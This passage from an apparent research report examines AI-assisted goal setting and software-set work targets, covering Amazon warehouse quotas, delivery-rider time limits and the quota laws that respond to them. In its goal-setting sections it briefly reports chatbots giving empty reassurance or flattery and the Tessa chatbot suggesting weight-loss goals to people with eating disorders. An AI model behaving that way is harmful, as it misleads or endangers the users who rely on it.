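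The wording of the question may explain the result better. Schimpf and colleagues asked people whether they intended to carry out the action they had planned, and it is harder to commit to a run after breakfast every Tuesday than to exercising more. People with precise plans could therefore have given lower ratings even if they were just as likely to exercise. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so they don't know who exercised more or whether anyone replaced an unsuitable goal with a better one.

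### Feeling answerable to Leon

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked employed adults, nearly all in the UK and the US, to set three career goals for the coming month, then followed up with them. One group just typed in their goals. A second group first answered written questions about their work and priorities. The third talked to Leon, an AI career coach that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. These conversations averaged 22 minutes and about 49 messages.

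After two weeks, people rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. Leon's advantage over no support was statistically significant (d = 0.33), but its advantage over the questionnaire was tiny (d = 0.08) and could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire's advantage over no support was not quite significant (d = 0.24).

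Leon did make people feel more accountable, meaning they expected to have to answer for their progress. They scored higher on accountability than the questionnaire group (d = 0.43) and the group with no support (d = 0.68). Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné think people respond to a chatbot that asks follow-up questions and offers to check in later much as they would to a person.

The paper's title claims more than its results support. Accountability was 0.51 points higher with Leon than with the questionnaire, and each extra point of accountability was associated with 0.29 points more progress. The product is about 0.15 points of progress, but the two groups' progress differed by only 0.11 points, so there was hardly any difference to explain. Leon did improve progress compared with no support, but accountability didn't explain a significant part of that gain.

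The effect may also fade, since average accountability across all three groups fell from 3.51 to 3.13 out of 7 over the two weeks. Someone who ignores a chatbot can delete the app, but they would have to face a human coach at the next session.

Many people also dropped out, and the researchers could analyse only 323 of the 517 they had randomly assigned. Of the 84 who didn't finish the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, probably because the app made them spend at least 20 minutes on it. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient and would have made good progress anyway, which would make the questionnaire look better than it is. Of the 105 people in the group with no support, 24 left no written goals, compared with none of those who talked to Leon, so some of Leon's advantage may come simply from getting people to write their goals down.

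A larger share of the goals set with Leon also had nothing to do with careers (40.3%, compared with 13.2% with no support and 10.6% with the questionnaire). The researchers had told the coach to follow users' own priorities rather than force goals on them. That may have helped people find goals they cared about, but in two weeks it may be easier to make progress on a hobby than on a promotion.

### Who chose the goal, and who wrote it

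AI reduced action in the GPT-5.2 experiment but increased progress in the Leon experiment. Who wrote the final goal explains much of this apparent conflict. GPT-5.2 chose the goals and wrote every word of them, and people lost about a point and a half of commitment on a seven-point scale. Leon's users worked out their goals with the coach and could steer it towards what mattered to them, and their commitment was about the same as everyone else's.

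The comparison groups differed as well. The people who outperformed GPT-5.2's users had reflected on their year and read about SMART goals before writing their own. They were more like the group that filled in the questionnaire than the group that got no support, and Leon did no better than the questionnaire either. The two experiments suggest that reflecting and then writing one's own goals works at least as well as getting them from an AI system, and that talking to an AI coach is better than no help.

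Authorship can't fully explain the results. Users of the feedback chatbot chose their own goals and supplied the details, and the researchers had told the chatbot to add no information when it summarised a goal. These users still reported a somewhat weaker intention to act than people who used the plain control. Perhaps being pressed about deadlines makes a goal feel less like one's own, even when the user supplies every answer.

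The experiments also don't separate choosing a goal from wording it. Someone might be happy for a chatbot to turn "get fit" into a weekly plan but resent being told to get fit. A researcher could test this by letting people choose their goals and having the model write up only half of those goals.

### Writing goals together

Chi and colleagues recommend that a chatbot start from the user's own draft and suggest changes. They also cite research on AI-assisted writing in which longer prompts made people feel more ownership of the text. The advice is sensible, but they didn't test it on goals. The Leon experiment comes closest to testing co-writing, but it measured whether goals matched people's interests and values, not whether people felt the goals were theirs.

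*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 638 real chats in which people used AI for programming, data analysis, writing or planning. The models contributed only 11% to 26% of the work of shaping goals, but their share was larger for the details. For example, someone might ask for a day out in Manhattan, and the model would add a rest stop after lunch.

These goals were for a task, but personal goals could easily develop in the same way. For example, a user decides to take up running, and the chatbot adds a schedule of three runs a week and a race in October. Those details determine how hard the goal is and when the user has failed.

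People may not notice how much the model contributed. When Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own chats, the participants' estimates of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample was very small, but the result shows a problem with judging a tool by whether users feel ownership of their goals. A user could feel that a goal was entirely their own even if the chatbot had supplied the number that makes it difficult.

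A chatbot can also influence what people write themselves. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with a language model and then wrote advice about it. Their advice reused words and ideas from the model's messages, and the conversation temporarily shifted their values towards more personal concerns. If the same happens with goals, asking users to write the final version wouldn't stop the model from influencing it.

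Still, people don't always go along with a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of research in education and health, describes an analysis of a week of messages between 38 students and an AI well-being coach. In nearly a third of what they wrote, the students asserted their own choices or acted on their own initiative, and all but one did so at least once.

Some users want more direction from a chatbot. Terblanche and Brown (2026), in *Rethinking directiveness in AI coaching chatbots*, tested two chatbots with 158 people born between 1980 and 1999. One recommended what to do, while the other mostly asked questions and let users find their own answers. People rated the directive chatbot higher, including for helping them attain their goals. The quasi-experiment used a single coaching session, so the ratings can't show whether anyone later reached a goal. The finding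 is compatible with the ownership results because both chatbots began by asking people what they wanted to achieve. The directive one then recommended ways to achieve it, but didn't choose the goal.

### After the first two weeks

Two weeks is enough time to start working toward a goal, but too little to reach most worthwhile ones. Over a longer period, people might come to accept a model's goal once they see some progress, or their enthusiasm for their own goals might fade. Chi and colleagues found a hint of such fading in their experiment. Commitment fell by 0.41 points among people who had written their own goals and by only 0.05 among those with the model's. The researchers say that commitment to the model's goals was already too low to fall much further, but it started above the middle of the scale, so it had plenty of room to fall. Even after the drop, people with their own goals were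 clearly more committed.

The longest-running evidence predates ChatGPT. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) compared two ten-month randomised trials, one with human coaches and one with a chatbot. In both trials, people who were coached made more progress towards their goals than people who weren't. That is encouraging for chatbots, but neither trial randomly assigned people to a human or a chatbot. Both also tested months of coaching, which could help even if it did nothing to improve the original goals.

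A more recent study, *Bloom* (2025), gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, either with or without a coach that used a language model. Activity rose in both groups, and the number of people who managed the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. People with the coach weren't clearly more active than those without it, even though they spent more than five times as long in the app. But they enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. That could help them keep exercising afterward, but the study was too small and short to show whether it does.

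None of these longer studies compared goals that a model wrote with goals that people wrote, so we don't know whether the gap Chi and colleagues found would last six months.

### Which goals does a model propose?

Even a goal that someone accepts gladly can be a poor choice. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the goals that 175 people and five language models chose for themselves in a computer game. Players decided which of six potions to brew and tried to work out the recipe, which took either two or four ingredients. Each model played 50 times.

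People picked the easier potions 61% of the time, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 picked them more often. Most of the models also repeated the same potion more than people did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 got more recipes right than people during the game, but did worse in a surprise test on all six potions because they had kept making the ones they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like a person, though it also chose from a narrower range of goals than people did.

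If models have the same preference when they propose goals to people, they would tend to offer easy and repetitive ones, much as the 2022 assistant did. But the models in this game were choosing goals for themselves, not for a user. A model given someone's reflection on the past year might choose differently.

Models might also propose similar goals to many people. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how models flatter users, compared models' answers to personal questions with human advice. The models' answers leaned more towards self-care, professional help, talking openly and deep breathing. These are reasonable suggestions for many people, but someone whose main problem is an unpaid bill needs different advice.

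A model may also help someone word a goal they can't reach. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote 130 requests for advice that each contained a serious obstacle, such as a rule that made the user ineligible for what they wanted. They checked whether each reply contained anything useful besides reassurance. Among 18 models, the share of replies that offered reassurance instead of useful help ranged from 0% to 37.7%, and more capable models generally did better. Some models made the opposite mistake and offered practical advice to people who only wanted comfort.

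In the most serious known case, a chatbot called Tessa suggested weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association in the US, which offered the service, suspended it in 2023, as Molinaro and colleagues recount. A weight-loss goal can be specific, measurable and time-bound, and a judge who saw only its wording could not know that it was dangerous for the person who received it.

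## What has happened where software sets the pace of paid work?

A warehouse picker who ignores a target set by software may get a written warning, so the target is harder to refuse than a goal suggested by a chatbot. Workplaces can therefore show what happens when people can't easily refuse such targets, although the targets' effects are hard to separate from those of monitoring, pay and the fear of losing the job.

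### How common it is

In the summer of 2024, the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software to manage people, from drawing up schedules to setting targets. According to *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of American firms used software in at least one of these ways, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are so high partly because they include software that only collects data.

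American and European firms differ much more in what they do with the software, as Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports from the same survey:

| Firms that use software to | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Show staff a leaderboard | about 50% | 7% |

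The OECD attributes the gap to regulation. Managers in different countries may also have understood the questions differently. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses, and some may have counted software that their firms rarely use. But this seems unlikely to fully explain a gap as wide as 67% to 4%.

Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 Flash Eurobarometer, an EU survey, which found that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap European firms used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring as a current use. If the 36% refers only to firms that use such tools, about 15% of all surveyed firms used them to monitor performance.

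Surveys of workers give lower figures. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, uses a 2024 survey in which 19% of employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks, and 10% said one determined their hours. The figures from firms and workers can both be right, because a firm counts as a user even if it monitors only one team. Tracking of hours is more common, and the European Commission (2025) reported that 37% of workers in the EU said their employers used AI or other tools to do it. None of these figures is the share of people whose targets come from software.

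### Amazon's moving standard

Amazon has more than 1,000 warehouses in the United States, with more than 740,000 workers. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report from the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), describes how the company sets their pace. Staff for Senator Bernie Sanders, who chaired the committee, interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon.

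Amazon chose the aim of fast delivery, and its systems turn this into three measures. A worker's rate is the number of items they handle per hour. Takt time is the average number of seconds between scans, and idle time is how long the worker goes without doing anything the system records. Pickers told the committee that Amazon expected up to 450 items an hour. Workers who seal small packages reported 600, which is one every six seconds and 5,400 in a shift with nine working hours. One packer had 37 seconds for each box, whether it held one item or thirty.

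Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. In its reply to the committee, it says it bases expectations on what the team at a site is achieving that week, adjusted for factors such as the season. But a standard that changes every week is still a quota if workers face discipline for missing it.

Amazon compares workers with others who do the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may get a warning. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that few workers lose their jobs this way. As with the clerks whom software ranked against each other, workers could land in the slowest 5% through bad luck alone. If all were equally good, each would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of landing there at least once in 50 weeks. In 2020 Amazon warned only those who were also working at half the expected rate or below, which would spare nearly everyone in this example. The committee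 couldn't establish whether that rule still applies.

Workers can also get into trouble without missing a rate. One worker said 48 minutes of idle time were due to several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, and gave a written warning for the other 34. A lower rate wouldn't have helped this worker, because the warning came from monitoring idle time.

Some workers told the committee that, to keep up, they skipped safety steps such as using a ladder properly or asking a colleague to help with a heavy item. They knew the safe method but felt they had no time for it, so this looks more like the clerk's rushed forms than a failure to notice the hazard. Testimony can't show how common such shortcuts are, since people with bad experiences are more likely to contact a Senate committee. Amazon points out that 135 people are about 0.018% of its frontline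 workforce.

Injury records are less selective. The committee calculated that in 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average, and that its workers were nearly twice as likely to get hurt as workers in other companies' warehouses. The second gap is wider because the industry average includes Amazon. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with those of other employers that have more than 1,000 workers. It also says that its rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, while its deliveries got faster.

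Amazon treats that fall as proof that speed doesn't cause injuries. But it also says deliveries got faster because it moved goods closer to customers and removed steps from the process, without pushing people harder. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast each picker works. The comparison with other companies doesn't show whether speed causes injuries either, because their warehouses may also differ in equipment and jobs.

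### What Amazon's own researchers found

In 2020 Amazon began Project Soteria, an internal study of why its warehouse workers got hurt. That March, the pandemic led Amazon to stop monitoring work rates, pause its automatic warnings for slowness and allow unlimited unpaid time off, which gave the researchers something close to an experiment. They concluded that the pause in warnings and the extra time off both reduced injuries, and they asked to keep the pause for further study. Senior managers refused and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries without lowering productivity.

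The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Amazon made all three changes within a few weeks, while the pandemic was also affecting demand and staffing. Austin Nichols, an Amazon economist, later testified that the study had not properly accounted for such factors. The researchers also found that in some warehouses a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. They suspected that stress and fear of dismissal raised the risk, but someone with a sore shoulder might slow down, get a warning and report the injury later.

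After the refusal, the researchers stopped looking for policies that would minimise injuries and looked instead for the highest rate that would keep the risk of injury below a set limit. For pickers, this analysis suggested 341 items an hour instead of 282. To keep injuries from rising, Amazon would have needed full staffing and more than seven times as much unpaid time off. The plan also called for many more warnings, which the same report had linked to injuries. The committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

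A trial at a warehouse in Washington State in 2021 had more encouraging results. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and injuries to muscles, nerves and tendons fell by half. The average picking rate fell from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, but ended higher than it had started. This is weak evidence, because the trial covered only one warehouse for three months and a small number of injuries can halve by chance. Still, it suggests that work can be made safer without slowing it for long.

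In 2022 a second team of Amazon researchers, called Core AI, disputed the link between speed and injuries. They found that people who handled more items per hour got hurt less, and suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury. But the team knew only how fast people worked, not how fast Amazon expected them to work. These invented figures for two warehouses show why that matters:

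| | Expected rate of 200 | Expected rate of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled picker | 230 an hour, 2% risk of injury | 260 an hour, 3% risk |
| Less skilled picker | 180 an hour, 5% risk | 210 an hour, 7% risk |

In each warehouse, the faster picker is hurt less often, but the higher expected rate makes both pickers work faster and get hurt more often. A researcher who saw only output and injuries would wrongly conclude that raising the rate was harmless. Core AI's report acknowledged that a high target might make people rush. The team also couldn't follow individuals over time, so they couldn't identify people who had slowed down because they were already hurt.

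Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker could make 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift before the risk of back injury became too high. That is about 216 an hour, well below the 300 that pickers averaged before the job-rotation trial. The researchers proposed software that would enforce the limit by making pickers take breaks. The committee says Amazon rejected the idea after testing its effect on customers, while Amazon says its trial showed that forced breaks didn't work.

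Software can also make the work physically easier. Amazon says that its algorithms now direct people to shelf positions between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulders by 7%. The company's figures measure strain rather than injuries.

### What the judges decided

Amazon has done better before judges than before the Senate committee. Washington State's labour department had cited the company for a pace of work that risked injuring people. Insurance Journal reported in July 2024 that, according to Amazon, a judge had dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The state's appeals board confirmed the decision that October, but the department planned to take the case to a higher court, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024).

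The ruling deserves weight because the judge heard weeks of testimony, including criticism of Project Soteria. But by Amazon's own account, he ruled that the state had not established that the pace was hazardous, which does not mean it was safe.

The federal cases ended without a ruling. In December 2024, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement with Amazon that avoided trials in ten cases and requires measures against strain injuries across the company. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000, according to Plant Services' *Amazon to pay $145K penalty and create corporate-wide ergonomic program*. In November 2026, New York State's labour department opened an investigation of a warehouse on Staten Island. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes workers' injuries there, but the publisher supports the union that campaigned for the investigation.

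### Thirty-eight minutes for three kilometres

Chinese food-delivery platforms, mainly Meituan and Ele.me, set a time limit for each order, using software to estimate how long it should take. They wanted quick deliveries because they were competing for customers. Riders who were late could lose part of their fee and get bad ratings. In 2020 the magazine Renwu reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018.

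Riders told the magazine that they sped, ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid being late. The software then used their faster trips to make its next estimates. One rider can't stop this ratchet effect by holding back, because the software also uses other riders' trips.

Speeding doesn't save much time. At 25 km/h, the standard maximum for electric bicycles in China, three kilometres takes 7.2 minutes. At 40 km/h it takes 4.5 minutes, so the rider gains less than three minutes. A slow kitchen or lift can easily delay the rider by that much. A time limit that includes the wait for the food makes riders responsible for a delay they don't control.

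The evidence is mostly testimony, though the case looks like a clear example of a target crowding out safety. Renwu also cited Shanghai police figures for the first half of 2017, when traffic accidents killed or injured a delivery worker every two and a half days on average. That count has no comparison group, and the number of deliveries was growing quickly. Riders are also paid per order, so they have a reason to hurry even without a time limit.

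The platforms responded within days. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which critics said shifted the company's responsibility onto customers. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. In 2021, after regulators told platforms not to use the strictest limits their algorithms could produce, Meituan explained that it calculated four time estimates for each order and used the longest. If the four were 31, 34, 36 and 38 minutes, the rider would get 38. Faster riding might cut the first estimate to 28, but the limit would stay at 38 unless the longest estimate also fell.

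Meituan later said it would phase out deductions for lateness by the end of 2025. This change leaves the time limit and the pay per order in place. Comparing accidents in cities where the deductions ended at different times would help show how much they had contributed to accidents.

### Ten dollars short of $330

Uber's software has set drivers much gentler targets. In 2017 The New York Times reported that drivers who tried to log off sometimes saw a message showing how close they were to an earnings figure. One driver was $10 short of $330. Uber sent the messages because it wanted more drivers on the road, and nothing happened to drivers who ignored them. The company said drivers could stop whenever they liked.

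The $330 in the prompt resembles a reference point in a laboratory experiment, since it was only a round number slightly above what the driver had earned. If drivers came to see it as a goal, stopping at $320 would feel like a loss. The research on taxi drivers makes this plausible for some people. The newspaper's report showed what Uber tried, but neither it nor the taxi research shows how many drivers accepted a number from an app or how much longer they drove.

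Trip bonuses have stronger incentives because there is money at stake. Suppose a driver earns $12 a trip and gets an extra $60 for completing 40 trips by Sunday night:

| Trips completed | Pay still available up to trip 40 | Average per remaining trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $540 | $13.50 |
| 20 | $300 | $15.00 |
| 35 | $120 | $24.00 |
| 39 | $72 | $72.00 |

The bonus barely matters at first, but the trip that earns it is worth six times the usual amount. A tired driver with 39 trips has a strong reason to do one more, and a driver who falls well behind may give up. A threshold like this made people in the anagram experiments more likely to lie, but a driver can't easily invent a trip when the app records it, so driving while tired is the more likely harm.

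Gad Allon, Maxime Cohen and Park Sinchaisri studied drivers' decisions at an American ride-hailing company and found that better pay encouraged them to work more. Some drivers eased off as they approached an income goal, while those who had already worked for a long time tended to continue. The study doesn't isolate the effect of a prompt or a trip threshold.

There is better evidence that the software helps drivers find passengers. Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger found in 2016 that the share of working time spent with a passenger in the car was about 30% higher on average for UberX drivers than for taxi drivers in several American cities. They gave better matching as one likely reason, along with Uber's scale, its flexible pricing and inefficient taxi rules. Drivers can benefit from better matching without having any target.

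*Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes Oxford research on 258 British drivers and 1.5 million trips. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023, drivers' hourly pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation, and Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. Other conditions may also have changed, so the new pricing may not explain the whole fall in pay. At the lower rate, a driver who wants to make £150 in a day has to work 7.9 hours instead of 6.8. Someone who saw only the longer day might blame the driver's target, which hadn't changed.

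### A score for every call

British call centres now use software to rate how well people speak to customers. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents said their employers recorded them constantly. Employers typically use the recordings for sentiment analysis, in which AI rates the emotional tone of a conversation.

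Employers introduced the software to make assessment more consistent, and outside suppliers provide it. According to the union representatives, the scores can change a worker's bonus by up to 40%, so someone with a possible bonus of £200 a month could lose £80. Some workers can ask a manager to review a bad score, but others find this hard to arrange.

Scoring every call could be fairer than having a supervisor listen to a few. Suppose an agent deserves an average of 80 points, and scores for single calls have a standard deviation of 15. The average of nine calls will typically be off by about 5 points (15/√9), while the average of 900 calls will typically be off by about 0.5. Scoring every call would therefore make an agent much less likely to lose money because a supervisor happened to hear three angry customers.

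Scoring more calls doesn't correct a consistent error, however. If the software takes 5 points off every call because it misreads an agent's accent, the agent's average will be 5 points too low whether the software scores nine calls or 900. Several representatives feared that accents and neurodivergent ways of speaking might lower scores, but the research didn't test whether they do. Workers have reported unexplained drops in their scores since the software arrived, and many managers don't seem to understand the scores well enough to explain the drops.

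This case doesn't fit the goal experiments well. Agents have a number to raise but don't know what would raise it, so they lack the specific goal and clear feedback that goal-setting theory recommends. Secrecy may make the score harder to game, but it also makes the score less useful as a guide to doing the job better. Pannini and Benassi studied how people felt about the scores, not whether customers got better help or whether agents neglected anything the software missed.

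Researchers found that call-centre agents felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Call centres that allow this may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain the difference. Even so, a manager who understands the score could correct one that wrongly marks an agent down for their accent, which more scoring can't do.

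### Separating the target from everything else

Eurofound's survey covers many more jobs than these cases. It measures job strain, where the demands of a job exceed the resources a worker has to meet them, such as support from colleagues. Employees had more strain if software scheduled their hours or monitored their performance. Software that allocated their tasks had the weakest link to strain.

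Performance monitoring also had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. People in strained jobs reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family and less engagement at work, and monitoring made each of these slightly worse than strain alone would predict. Task allocation didn't have this effect. Automated scheduling may have helped people in strained jobs a little, though that result was marginally significant.

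These are correlations from a single survey, and employers may install monitoring in jobs that were already stressful. People with algorithmic management were also more likely to say that performance targets determined their pace, so some of the harm that Eurofound associates with monitoring could come from the targets. A Swedish survey published by FEPS, a centre-left European think tank, has the same problem. Warehouse workers with more algorithmic control reported less autonomy, less trust and a heavier workload, but "control" includes several practices.

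TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, cites evidence from Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have real influence over company decisions. Those workers may also have obtained lower targets or more secure jobs, and either could explain the difference.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a target only when the target changes and the rest of the job doesn't. The closest case is the Chinese medical-device company, where some branches halved their quota for AI queries while monitoring stayed the same, and gaming of the quota fell sharply. But managers rather than software set that quota, and it covered a small part of people's work.

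The barcode experiment at the Chinese warehouse provides the best evidence of a gain in output, and the pickers in it had no target rate. An employer might therefore get some of the benefits of software without setting a quota.

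## What does the law require of targets set by software?

The laws an employer must follow when setting a quota vary a good deal from place to place. Some limit the target itself, for example by barring a quota that leaves workers no time to go to the toilet. Others cover the data the software uses, what the employer must tell workers, and whether a person must review decisions.

A quota can satisfy all the rules about data, disclosure and review and still be too high. Suppose software sets warehouse pickers a quota of 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The employer has told them the quota in writing, the software counts correctly, a manager reviews every warning, and everyone gets their breaks. But most of the pickers need 14 seconds to lift an item properly, so they can safely handle about 257 an hour and reach 300 only by twisting and overreaching.

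### What California bars

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (2021), or AB 701, was the first American law on warehouse quotas. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work within a set period that workers can be punished for missing. A requirement to keep a conveyor belt clear also counts as a quota, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*.

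Employers must give each worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalties. They can't punish anyone for missing a quota they haven't disclosed.

Under the law, workers also don't have to meet a quota that prevents them from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there) or following the state's health and safety rules. Suppose a warehouse requires 2,400 items in eight paid hours, and a picker working at top speed can handle 300 an hour. Two ten-minute rest breaks and ten minutes for the toilet leave seven and a half hours, enough for 2,250 items. The picker can meet the quota only by skipping breaks, so it is unlawful.

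The quota of 300 an hour is a harder case, because those pickers do get their breaks. The quota is unlawful if they can reach it only by climbing the shelves without a ladder a safety rule requires. But if the danger comes from thousands of hurried lifts, someone has to show which safety law or standard the quota prevents the pickers from following. Washington State's labour department tried to prove under the state's own safety law that Amazon's pace was hazardous, and lost.

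Another clause counts time workers spend following safety rules as productive time. This should keep a picker from being warned for idle time while fetching a ladder, but it may not help the picker meet an hourly quota. If fetching the ladder takes five minutes, a picker who otherwise handles 300 items an hour will finish 275 and miss a quota of 300 unless the employer allows for the lost time.

Workers who believe a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety rule can ask for their last 90 days of speed data. If the employer punishes them within 90 days of their first request of the year, or within 90 days of a complaint about a quota, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. Workers can also ask a court to order the employer to comply.

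Injury records may be a better way to challenge the quota of 300, because they don't depend on a picker complaining. If a warehouse's injury rate is at least 1.5 times the industry average, state safety officials must notify the Labor Commissioner, who decides whether to investigate. The commissioner would still have to show that the quota broke the law.

### Fines for missing notices

In May 2024 the commissioner cited Amazon for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses near Los Angeles. 404 Media reported penalties of $5,901,700, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that nearly 3,000 workers were affected, which works out to about 20 violations and $2,000 in penalties per worker.

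Amazon appealed and repeated that it has no fixed quotas, according to Fortune (2024). The dispute may therefore depend partly on whether California's definition of a quota covers a standard that changes with the team's results.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, an advocacy group, counted $7.8 million in penalties under the law between September 2023 and June 2024, with Amazon accounting for about three-quarters of the total. But the commissioner penalised Amazon for not disclosing its quotas, and the company could have avoided these fines by giving workers the same quotas in writing.

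The fines can't show whether warehouses became slower or safer. AB 701 required the commissioner to report to the legislature by January 2023 on quotas at warehouses with above-average injury rates, but a report after one year could show little about the law's effect. Researchers could compare injuries before and after 2022 at California warehouses and at the same companies' warehouses in states without such a law. Without that comparison, a fall in California's injuries wouldn't prove much, because Amazon says its injury rate had been falling since 2019.

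### Seven states

New York and Minnesota introduced similar laws in 2023, Washington in 2024, and Oregon in January 2025. Connecticut's took effect in July 2026. Rhode Island's governor signed the seventh such law on June 18, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Connecticut goes further than the others in regulating how employers design quotas. Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, an article by a law firm that represents employers, describes two new limits. A quota can't measure a worker's total output over less than a working day, and it can't be based solely on ranking workers against each other.

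The first limit lets a picker who has heavy goods in the morning catch up in the afternoon. It wouldn't stop an employer from replacing the quota of 300 items an hour with one of 2,700 items in nine working hours. A picker who can safely handle 257 an hour would still end the day nearly 400 short.

The second limit rules out a target set purely at the pace of the fastest quarter of workers, like the clerks' target in an earlier example. An employer might get around it by combining the ranking with a fixed minimum. Brightmine's *Connecticut Limits Production Quotas for Warehouse Workers* lists the kinds of quota the state bars, and the list doesn't include quotas that are unsafe for other reasons, such as strain.

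The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026) gives workers more information by letting them request combined speed data on colleagues who do comparable work, as well as their own data. A picker who keeps missing a quota of 300 an hour could then find out whether most colleagues miss it too. Employers must also announce a new or changed quota at least two days in advance, which would be difficult if the quota depends on what the team achieves that same week.

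Other states have rejected such laws. Illinois's governor vetoed one in March 2025, though a legislator introduced another in February 2026. A Virginia senate committee defeated a bill that month. Littler reported in March 2026 that a federal bill from July 2025 had made little progress.

### The employers' case

Freedman (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, argued two months before Connecticut's law took effect that it would drive warehouses out of the state. He says the law stops employers from comparing workers, however little someone produces, and that colleagues will resent it when slow workers face no consequences. Littler describes a narrower ban, which covers only quotas based *solely* on ranking. Freedman's worry about morale is reasonable, but on Littler's reading an employer can still set a fixed minimum and discipline people who miss it.

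The Virginia Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to its state's bill, arguing that existing laws already require safe workplaces and breaks. Existing safety law could in principle stop the quota of 300 if an inspector could prove that the pace was a serious hazard, but Amazon's victory in Washington shows how hard that is. Employers can argue that the state lost because it had no good evidence of danger, while supporters of quota laws can argue that inspectors need a clearer rule.

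The Virginia chamber also cites Illinois's veto, which it attributes partly to vague definitions and unclear enforcement. A law could avoid vagueness by setting a maximum number of items an hour, but a safe pace for envelopes would be dangerous for boxes of cat litter. If the rule varies by job, people can more easily dispute what is safe.

### Undue pressure on platform workers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive addresses the problem more directly, but only for people who get work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems in any way that puts undue pressure on platform workers or endangers their safety or health. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

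If a platform allows a rider 38 minutes for a delivery that takes 42 minutes at a safe speed, the pressure itself could make the system unlawful, even if the rider can't identify a specific safety rule that the time limit made them break. Courts will have to decide how much pressure is "undue", because the directive sets no numerical limit.

The ban on undue pressure protects only riders who are employees or whom the law treats as employees. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* explains that the directive makes this status easier to establish by presuming employment, though a platform can try to rebut the presumption. Riders who really are self-employed still have rights to information about the software and to human review of important decisions.

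The directive also depends on national governments to pass the necessary laws. Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging them to do so two days before the deadline. On December 2 the Commission asked them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

Ordinary warehouse employees don't work through a platform, so the ban wouldn't apply to the quota of 300. A 1989 EU directive on workplace safety does cover them. It requires employers to assess risks and adapt work to the individual, partly to reduce the harm to health from working at a predetermined rate, so European employers have some grounds to say that the law already deals with unsafe targets. But like the American safety laws, the directive sets no maximum pace, so someone still has to show that a particular quota is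 dangerous.

### Correct data, unreasonable target

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that privacy law can't fill this gap, because lawmakers didn't design it to protect working conditions or to give workers a collective say in them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how employers handle personal data and restricts some fully automated decisions. It could help a picker who picked 300 items when the software's count was 250, or one who was fired without human involvement.

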